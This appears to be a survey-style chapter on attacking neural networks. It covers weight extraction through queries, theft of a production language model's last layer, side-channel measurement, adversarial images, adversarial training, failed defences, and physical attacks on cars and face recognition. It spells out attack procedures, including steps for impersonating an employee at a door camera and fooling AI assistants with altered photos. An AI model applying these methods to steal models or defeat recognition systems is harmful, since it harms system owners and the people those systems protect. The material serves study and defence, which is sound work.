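Here *aᵢ* is the unit's weight for input *i*, and *c* is the unit's effect on the output. The contributions of all other units cancel because they are linear near *x**. Dividing the result for one input by the result for another removes *c* and leaves the ratio of the two weights, apart from its sign. The attacker gets the sign by moving along both inputs at once. The unit's bias follows because the unit's input is zero at the kink.

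The search also finds kinks from deeper layers, but the attacker can usually recognise them because their results don't match, whereas two kinks of the same first-layer unit give the same weight ratios. Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer as if it were the first.

From the second layer on, the attacker can't set each of a unit's inputs freely, because they all come from the previous layer. Carlini and colleagues instead made small random changes to the picture, calculated how these changed the unit's inputs, and solved linear equations for its weights. About half of the inputs are zero at any given kink, and their weights can't be recovered from that kink, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same unit.

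The largest network they recovered classified handwritten digits and had one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. At the $1 per 1,000 queries assumed for the door service, that would cost about $3,000. Their deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. Deeper networks were harder to recover because small errors in one layer grow in the next, and because the attack had to find the signs in most layers by trying every combination. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to try.

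### Signs and deeper layers

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. At one of a unit's kinks, the attacker changes the input in a direction that affects this unit strongly and the others weakly, and then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change on to the output only on its active side, so the attacker compares the two output changes to infer the unit's sign. A single comparison can give the wrong sign, so the researchers combined results from 200 kinks per unit. They found all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

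That figure can mislead, because the experiment assumed the weights were already known up to their signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that no existing method could efficiently recover those weights beyond the third hidden layer. Kinks from deeper layers were sometimes mistaken for kinks of the layer under attack, and the linear equations often contained too little information to determine the weights. After addressing both problems, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone, though each layer had only eight units.

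Their results also show why the share of recovered weights is a poor measure of success. On a network trained on small colour photographs, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but the output depended only on recovered weights for just about 73% of inputs. The method cannot recover some weights, however many kinks the attacker collects. If a unit's kinks all occur where a particular unit in the previous layer is switched off, none of them reveals the weight between the two, even if both units are active together on other inputs. With 16 units per layer, accumulated numerical errors stopped the attack at the seventh layer.

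### Recovery from labels alone

If the door service returns only a name, the attacker can't measure slopes. But the decision boundary between two names consists of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a unit's kink. An attacker can find the boundary by trial, follow it to a bend and measure its direction on both sides. Several bends caused by the same unit determine that unit's weights up to scale and sign.

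Signs were again the main obstacle for the successors to *Cryptanalytic Extraction*. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report that a label-only method from 2024 needed exponential time to find them. A polynomial-time method followed in 2025, but its tests on trained networks relied on direct access to the internal states. Ito and colleagues recover the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without extra queries.

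The attack recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs, but these figures don't directly measure agreement on the images a customer would send. Each smaller network took about 5.3 billion queries, and each larger one took about 106 billion. At the door service's assumed price, copying one of the larger networks would cost about $106 million, although it has only about 14,000 parameters.

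*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to group bends by unit and extends label-only attacks to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network of a type long used to read digits. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at many positions in an image, and the attack uses this repetition.

### The largest recoveries and their assumptions

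In late 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a transformer block with over a million parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, consist of many such blocks in a row. The table compares this result with the other recoveries from queries alone.

| Study | Network | What each query returned | Queries | Result |
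|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Raw output | About 3 million | Weights recovered almost exactly |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers, about 25,000 parameters | Raw outputs | About 930 million | No missing weights involved for 73% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers, about 14,000 parameters | Label only | About 106 billion | Over 99.7% agreement on random inputs |
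| Zheng and colleagues | One transformer block, 1,049,088 parameters | A list of 256 numbers | Under 500,000 | Output error below 1%, even with 16-bit arithmetic |

The transformer block needed far fewer queries partly because each answer contained 256 numbers. The attacker could also feed any numbers directly into the block, whereas a customer of a language model can only send text, which passes through dozens of blocks before the model produces an answer. The block was also synthetic, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone can recover a commercial language model.

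Later work has weakened some of the assumptions that Carlini and colleagues made in 2020. They considered ReLU units the only fundamental requirement, but Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, recover weights and biases from networks with smooth units, which have no kinks. Numerical precision has also become less of a barrier. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that query attacks don't apply to its larger convolutional networks, because the attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and these networks use 16 bits. Zheng and colleagues show that 16-bit arithmetic does not by itself prevent recovery, though only for one block and with unusually informative answers.

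These attacks make other assumptions that still limit their use against a service like the door's. Most require the attacker to know the architecture, and they send inputs that are not valid pictures. Liu and colleagues searched inputs with values between -1,000 and 1,000, and measuring a slope requires changing the input by much less than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit pixel values. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round those changes away. Size is another obstacle, since practical image networks may have hundreds of millions of parameters. For now, an attacker who wants to copy the door network would do better to train a substitute.

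Claims of exact recovery also need careful reading. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and even the target's parameters. They report this access separately from the label queries.

### The last layer of a language model

An attacker can recover one layer of a very large model without solving for the rest. A language model's last layer turns its hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, into a raw score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes this step as multiplication by a matrix *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns.

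Suppose the attacker sends *n* prompts and writes the full list of raw scores for each as a column of a matrix *Q*. Then

*Q* = *W H*,

where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others, and the rank of *Q* cannot exceed *h*. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *h* is 4,096, the attacker can collect about 4,096 independent columns, after which every new answer is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals *h*.

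The attacker can also use the columns to recover *W* up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix *A*, because (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*H*) gives the same *Q*. In a toy model with three tokens and *h* = 1, *W* might be the column (1, 2, −1). Every answer is then a multiple of it, such as (2, 4, −2) or (5, 10, −5), so the attacker learns *W* up to a constant.

The attack needs precise answers because rounding moves each column slightly off the pattern. With mild rounding, the attacker can still see that *h* directions account for nearly all the variation, but coarse rounding hides this. The model must also have more outputs than hidden numbers. The attack would work on a door network that computed its 500 scores from 128 numbers, but not on one that used 512, because a matrix with 500 scores per column can't have a rank above 500.

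Commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, not the raw scores for all of them. But customers could add a bias to any token's score, which pushed that token into the list and let them work out its original score. The researchers used this to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 each. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, and OpenAI stopped customers from using the bias to get log-probabilities for more tokens. The attack is now more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can also infer scores from which token the model outputs. Neither version of the attack reveals the inner layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters.

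### Reading the hardware

These methods all use only the function the network computes, so they would work equally well on any machine that ran it. A side-channel attack instead measures physical effects of the computation, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws or which parts of memory it uses.

These measurements often reveal the architecture because different layers take different amounts of time and memory. A program on the same machine may be able to observe these differences. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called Leaky DNN, in which the attacker shares a graphics processor with the target and infers the target's layer sizes from delays when the processor switches between users. Power readings can sometimes be collected through software, without physical access. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024),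 an attack called GammaKnife did this and identified the architecture of well-known image networks with about 90% accuracy.

Recovering the weights requires finer measurements. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) explains the usual technique, correlation power analysis. To find one 8-bit weight, an attacker can predict, for each of its 256 possible values, how the power draw would vary over many known inputs. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one, and the attacker repeats this for the next weight.

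In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe close to the chip to extract parameters in this way from Tensor Cores, which do much of the computation in modern graphics processors. They also detected leakage from language models through glass at 100 cm, but that part of the work was exploratory and did not recover a model.

The company needs different protection against each kind of attack. Returning only names makes recovery through queries much harder but does not stop someone who can measure the computer beside the door. Shielding that computer, or moving the network to a guarded data centre, hinders measurement but not queries. Some attackers could also combine the two approaches. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes a method by Coqueret and co-authors that uses electromagnetic measurements to see whether ReLU units are on or off, and then recovers the weights through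 queries.

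## Adversarial images

An attack on a visual system makes the network give wrong answers, whereas model inversion and extraction don't change its answers. Most research on such attacks has studied small changes to the image file. An attacker can also print or wear a pattern, but the pattern then has to fool the network when seen through a camera.

### The size of the change

Suppose that *x* is a picture with values between 0 and 1, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is a list of changes, one for each number in the picture. Then *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example within the limit *ε* if

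‖*δ*‖_∞ ≤ *ε* and the network's top answer for *x* + *δ* is not *y*.

Here ‖*δ*‖_∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image. A common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value of an 8-bit image up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few large changes if the rest are small.

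A result on adversarial images means little unless it states how much the attacker may change each pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey one, which would fool any classifier.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and looks for the change *δ* that maximises the loss *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label *t* and minimises *L*(*x* + *δ*, *t*). An employee who wants to enter without appearing in the door's log can use an untargeted attack if the network gives some colleague's name with enough confidence. A stranger who wants to impersonate employee 212 needs a targeted attack.

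A stranger who only wants the door to open falls between these two cases. Any of the 500 employees' labels will open it, so the stranger can aim for the one that requires the smallest change.

Avoiding recognition (an untargeted attack) is usually easier than impersonating a chosen person (a targeted attack). In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures so that AI assistants would mistake each person for another of the ten. The alterations stayed within a perturbation limit of 8/255. Four assistants failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in 22% to 54%. Success in a targeted attack is therefore better evidence of an attacker's ability, and a defence should have to withstand untargeted attacks because they are easier to carry out.

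### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained with a linear model how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose that a model's score is a weighted sum of the picture's values, *w*ᵀ*x*. Changing the picture by *δ* changes the score by *w*ᵀ*δ*. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight by *ε* and decreases every value that has a negative weight by *ε*. If there are *n* values and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by

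*ε* · *m* · *n*.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.001 and each value can change by up to 8/255, the score can rise by 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7. If this score is an input to softmax and the other inputs stay the same, that rise increases the confidence in a name from 1% to about 53%.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If each value went up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 8/255 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.012. This is why a network can classify grainy photos accurately and still misclassify adversarial images.

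A deep network has no single list of weights, but its input gradient gives the slope of the loss for each value in the picture. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction of the signs of these slopes:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The method needs only one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.25. This limit is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost purely black and white. A network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

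They took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, so if the explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes can still add up because a picture contains many values, but linearity alone does not explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

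### Projected gradient descent

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
2. One backward pass gives the input gradient at the current picture.
3. The attacker moves every value by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
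4. Any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, and may start again from other random points.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π( *x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ᵗ, *y*)) ).

For example, if a pixel's original value is 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2, the pixel must stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

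PGD could get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs produced different altered pictures with very similar losses. The team concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better.

### Attacks through queries

An attacker who receives confidence scores can run a similar search with a gradient estimated from queries. With label-only access there is no score to follow, but the attacker can walk along the decision boundary. A stranger who has a photograph of employee 212 could proceed as follows:

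1. The stranger starts with that photograph, which the network already labels correctly.
2. The stranger blends it with a picture of their own face and looks for the mixture at which the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the distance.
3. From that point, the stranger submits many slightly altered pictures. The ones that keep the label "employee 212" show roughly which direction leads away from the boundary.
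4. The stranger takes a step in that direction and blends towards their own face again, which usually reaches the boundary at a closer point.

After each successful round, the network still classifies the picture as "employee 212", but the picture looks more like the stranger. The attack succeeds when the picture is within *ε* of the stranger's own picture.

Specially trained networks resist black-box attacks much better than ordinary ones. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best black-box attack adapted to such defences succeeded on at most 12.5% of images against the strongest ImageNet network. That attack prepared its images on a robust substitute model.

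### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Its error on the altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

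Resistance to a one-step attack may not extend to a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues found that with large limits, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. They therefore trained against PGD itself and described the task as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖_∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

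The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change to each photograph. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters *θ* to lower the loss on the changed photographs. For each batch, the company would run PGD against the current door network and then update the network on the altered photographs. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the limit could succeed. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so training against it does not prove that every such attack would fail.

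On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires an attack first. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also requires a larger network. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label.

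Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of them correctly after standard training but 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. With a limit of ±8/255, the robust networks' accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it was 8.5 points lower. Many of the CIFAR comparisons used similar rather than identical designs, and counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. At the door, a loss of 8 points would mean about 40 more errors for every 500 pictures.

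The protection also mainly covers the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel value may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing.

### Why many published defences failed

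Many other defences looked strong because their designers had tested them with attacks that could not get a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient in one of three ways, and the researchers found a way around each.

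| Problem for the attacker | Typical cause | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | A step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative | Run the step normally but replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
| The gradient is random | The defence alters each picture at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random alterations |
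| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A very long chain of computations | Search over a different set of variables that avoids the chain |

Suppose the company added a filter that cleans up each picture before the network receives it. If the filter includes rounding, PGD gets no usable gradient. But the filtered picture is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

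Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits set by the original papers. The six kept an accuracy of 0% to 9%, not counting the adversarial training that some of them added. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not obscure the gradient, and the attacks did not contradict its published results.

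Some test results can reveal such defences. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box attack. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed. If any of these conditions does not hold, the attack is probably not working properly, and the defence's score is weak evidence of its robustness.

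Researchers now expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. Such tests are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Defending is harder than attacking because a defence fails if even one method works against it.

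*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The paper also tests whether AI agents can break defences without human help. The best agent broke 21% of the defences in real research code. That share is probably higher now, since AI models have improved greatly.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) describes a defence that consistently shifts the direction an attacker infers from the model's scores. An attacker can remove random noise by averaging many queries, but this does not remove a consistent shift. The defence did better than two others against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. This result is encouraging, but another attack designed around the shift could still defeat the defence.

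### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table gives the most robust network Bunzel found on each RobustBench list in July 2026, with the best ordinary network for comparison.

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
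|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ norm of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% in 2017, measured with the PGD attack, to 75%, measured with AutoAttack, which is a harder test. On ImageNet, attacks within half the perturbation limit used on CIFAR-10 still make the best network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

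The four leading networks and the newest entry on the leaderboard all date from 2024, so the leaderboard shows no progress in 2025 or 2026. This may partly reflect a change of interest, since Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has moved on to language models. They regard robustness to small changes as still largely unsolved.

### Whether scale has helped

Larger networks and more data have helped, but they require a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a series of networks on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. They predicted from the trend that accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. That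 estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and better ones could change it.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their network and often got them wrong too. With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, in some cases because the attack had made the picture look like a different animal. Without those pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that a change of 8/255 is not always negligible on such small pictures.

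In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. The attacks placed geometric masks over images, corrupted them or changed their style. Unlike PGD, they did not search for the most damaging small change. The results therefore describe resistance to visible disturbances and do not show that larger models would withstand PGD.

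### Whether tiny changes are a realistic threat

Critics object that nobody attacks a real system this way. A stranger at the door cannot change 150,528 pixel values by 3% each, because the camera produces them. The stranger also has no reason to keep changes within 8/255, and could wear a mask, hold up a photograph or follow an employee inside. A defence that takes years to gain a few points on CIFAR-10 does not prevent any of these attacks.

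The main reply is that testing a network with small changes measures its worst-case behaviour. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this as one reason to study them, along with security and the comparison between machines and people. Tests on ordinary photographs or with random noise show how often a network fails by chance, but not how badly it fails when someone looks for its weaknesses. Limiting the size of the changes also makes defences easier to compare, because a person would nearly always give the altered picture the same label as the original.

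Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes to an image as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. An attacker who can alter an image freely can also make small changes, so a network that fails against them cannot be secure against that attacker. This argument does not apply to an attacker who can only stand in front of a camera, because some changes to an image file may be impossible to produce with a physical object. The benchmark score is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from this second kind of attacker.

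There is also evidence that a good robustness score does not guarantee that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, on each of which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on its own pictures. The average has to be 50%, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

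The objection is weakest where the attacker supplies the image file. Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls every pixel value and may need the change to be invisible to other users. Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial examples long had little practical consequence, but argue that this changed once people began asking AI assistants what a picture shows. They ran ordinary PGD on publicly available models and fooled the assistants without access to their internals.

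## Attacks on cameras and multimodal assistants

A stranger in front of a door camera can choose what to wear or hold but cannot edit the camera's pixels directly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the difficulties this causes for an attacker who alters a road sign. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, as do the light and weather. The attacker cannot control the background. A change may be too faint for the camera to register, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour.

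Printing alone can destroy an attack that relies on small pixel changes. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first fooled face-recognition networks digitally, by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. When they printed and scanned such a pattern, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times the size of the attack.

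Bolder patterns also lose strength when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches against two object detectors, networks that find and label the objects in a scene. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.96 and 0.98. It fell to 0.55 and 0.77 when the researchers inserted the patches into the image files, but only to 0.88 and 0.93 when they printed the patches and placed them in the scene. Distance weakens patches further. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), average precision, a standard score for detectors, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres.

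The network is also only part of a system. Other software may locate the face, crop it, compare several frames and check that a live person is present, and the attack has to work despite all of these steps.

### Optimising over many views

An attacker can prepare for this variation by simulating it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method named expectation over transformation, which looks for one pattern that works on average across many random views. It chooses the altered object *x′* to

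maximise the average over *t* of log *p_y*(*t*(*x′*)), while the average of *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) stays below *ε*.

Here *x* is the original object and *y* is the label the attacker wants. Each *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a brightness change or camera noise, and *d* measures how different the two versions look.

To design glasses for the door, an attacker could draw them onto photographs of their own face, varying the position, size and lighting slightly. The attacker computes how changing the pattern would affect the score for employee 212 in each version, then adjusts the pattern to raise the average score. Repeating this with new random versions favours features that work in most views over those that work in only one.

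For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering it in 3D from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball made the same way was classified as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. In both cases the researchers knew the classifier's parameters. They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, so physical attacks tend to be more visible to people than digital ones.

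### Spectacles, stickers and patches

Sharif and colleagues had already used a simpler form of this averaging in 2016 to print spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. They chose the pattern *r* on the frames to minimise

Σₓ *L*(*x* + *r*, *y*) + *κ₁* · TV(*r*) + *κ₂* · NPS(*r*).

The sum covers many photographs *x* of the wearer, and *L* is the usual loss for the target person *y*. TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture. NPS penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants *κ₁* and *κ₂* balance the three terms.

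Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about $0.22 each to print, and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. One of the networks recognised 10 people and the other 143, and the researchers had full access to both. The wearers avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one of them needed larger frames to fool the 10-person network.

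Impersonation succeeded less consistently. Each wearer tried to pass for one randomly chosen person on each network, which gave six pairs of wearer and target. Two pairs succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the network also had to reach a minimum score, as at the door, the success rates of the middle pairs fell to 48% and 75%, and those of the weakest pairs fell to zero.

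Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They developed the pattern using real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, along with simulated changes. The attack succeeded on all stationary test images and on 84.8% of video frames from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

These figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, knew its parameters and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With less careful cropping, the success rate fell to about 70%. A real car must find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the early altered signs did not work against detectors, the networks that do both. Eykholt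 and colleagues later extended their method to one such detector.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes an undisguised sticker, optimised over random images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in any scene, even one the attacker had not seen. When Brown and colleagues put the sticker next to a banana on a table, a classifier went from 97% confident of a banana to 99% confident of a toaster. They think the attack works because a classifier must give one label to an image with several objects, and so learns to report the most conspicuous one. An attacker could print a patch that someone else designed. However, on a third-party recognition app the patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

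### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), gave a much less alarming result. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. They prepared the patterns on two public detectors, stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove four recent production cars past the signs.

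Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks prepared on one model and tried on another.

Part of the explanation is that cars keep signs in memory. Three of the four cars needed only one second to register a sign, and still treated it as present after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. Suppose that a car has *m* chances to register a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability *f*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

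P(hide) = *fᵐ*,  P(appear) = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵐ*.

With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and making one appear about 97%. Earlier studies averaged the success rate over distances and would have reported 50% for both.

Memory explains only part of the gap. All six attacks failed on one car that did not keep stop signs in memory, while the car that two attacks fooled did keep them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably account for much of the rest.

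In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but are classified by detectors as traffic signs. Two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

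Ma and colleagues watched the cars' displays and did not test whether the cars would brake. In a separate simulation, a false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. The attack worked on two cars, so at least some commercial systems are vulnerable, but a test of two cars on a sunny afternoon is too small to show how common the weakness is.

### Tests on commercial face recognition

Displaying the pattern on a phone screen avoids the printing problem. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) used three public face-recognition models to prepare patterns, then displayed them on a smartphone held near the mouth. Five volunteers tried to stop a commercial camera from recognising them. Two versions of the attack succeeded in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older attacks displayed in the same way. Plain black or white screens and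 random patterns did not have this effect, so the attack did not work simply by covering part of the face.

The study did not test impersonation. A pattern that only prevents recognition would usually stop an employee from getting through the door, so it would be more useful for avoiding a surveillance camera.

Commercial systems may also include anti-spoofing checks, which look for signs that the face in front of the camera is not real. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that these checks can detect flat accessories, which are also less effective against commercial systems in general. But it also reports that three-dimensional adversarial objects evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems in physical tests.

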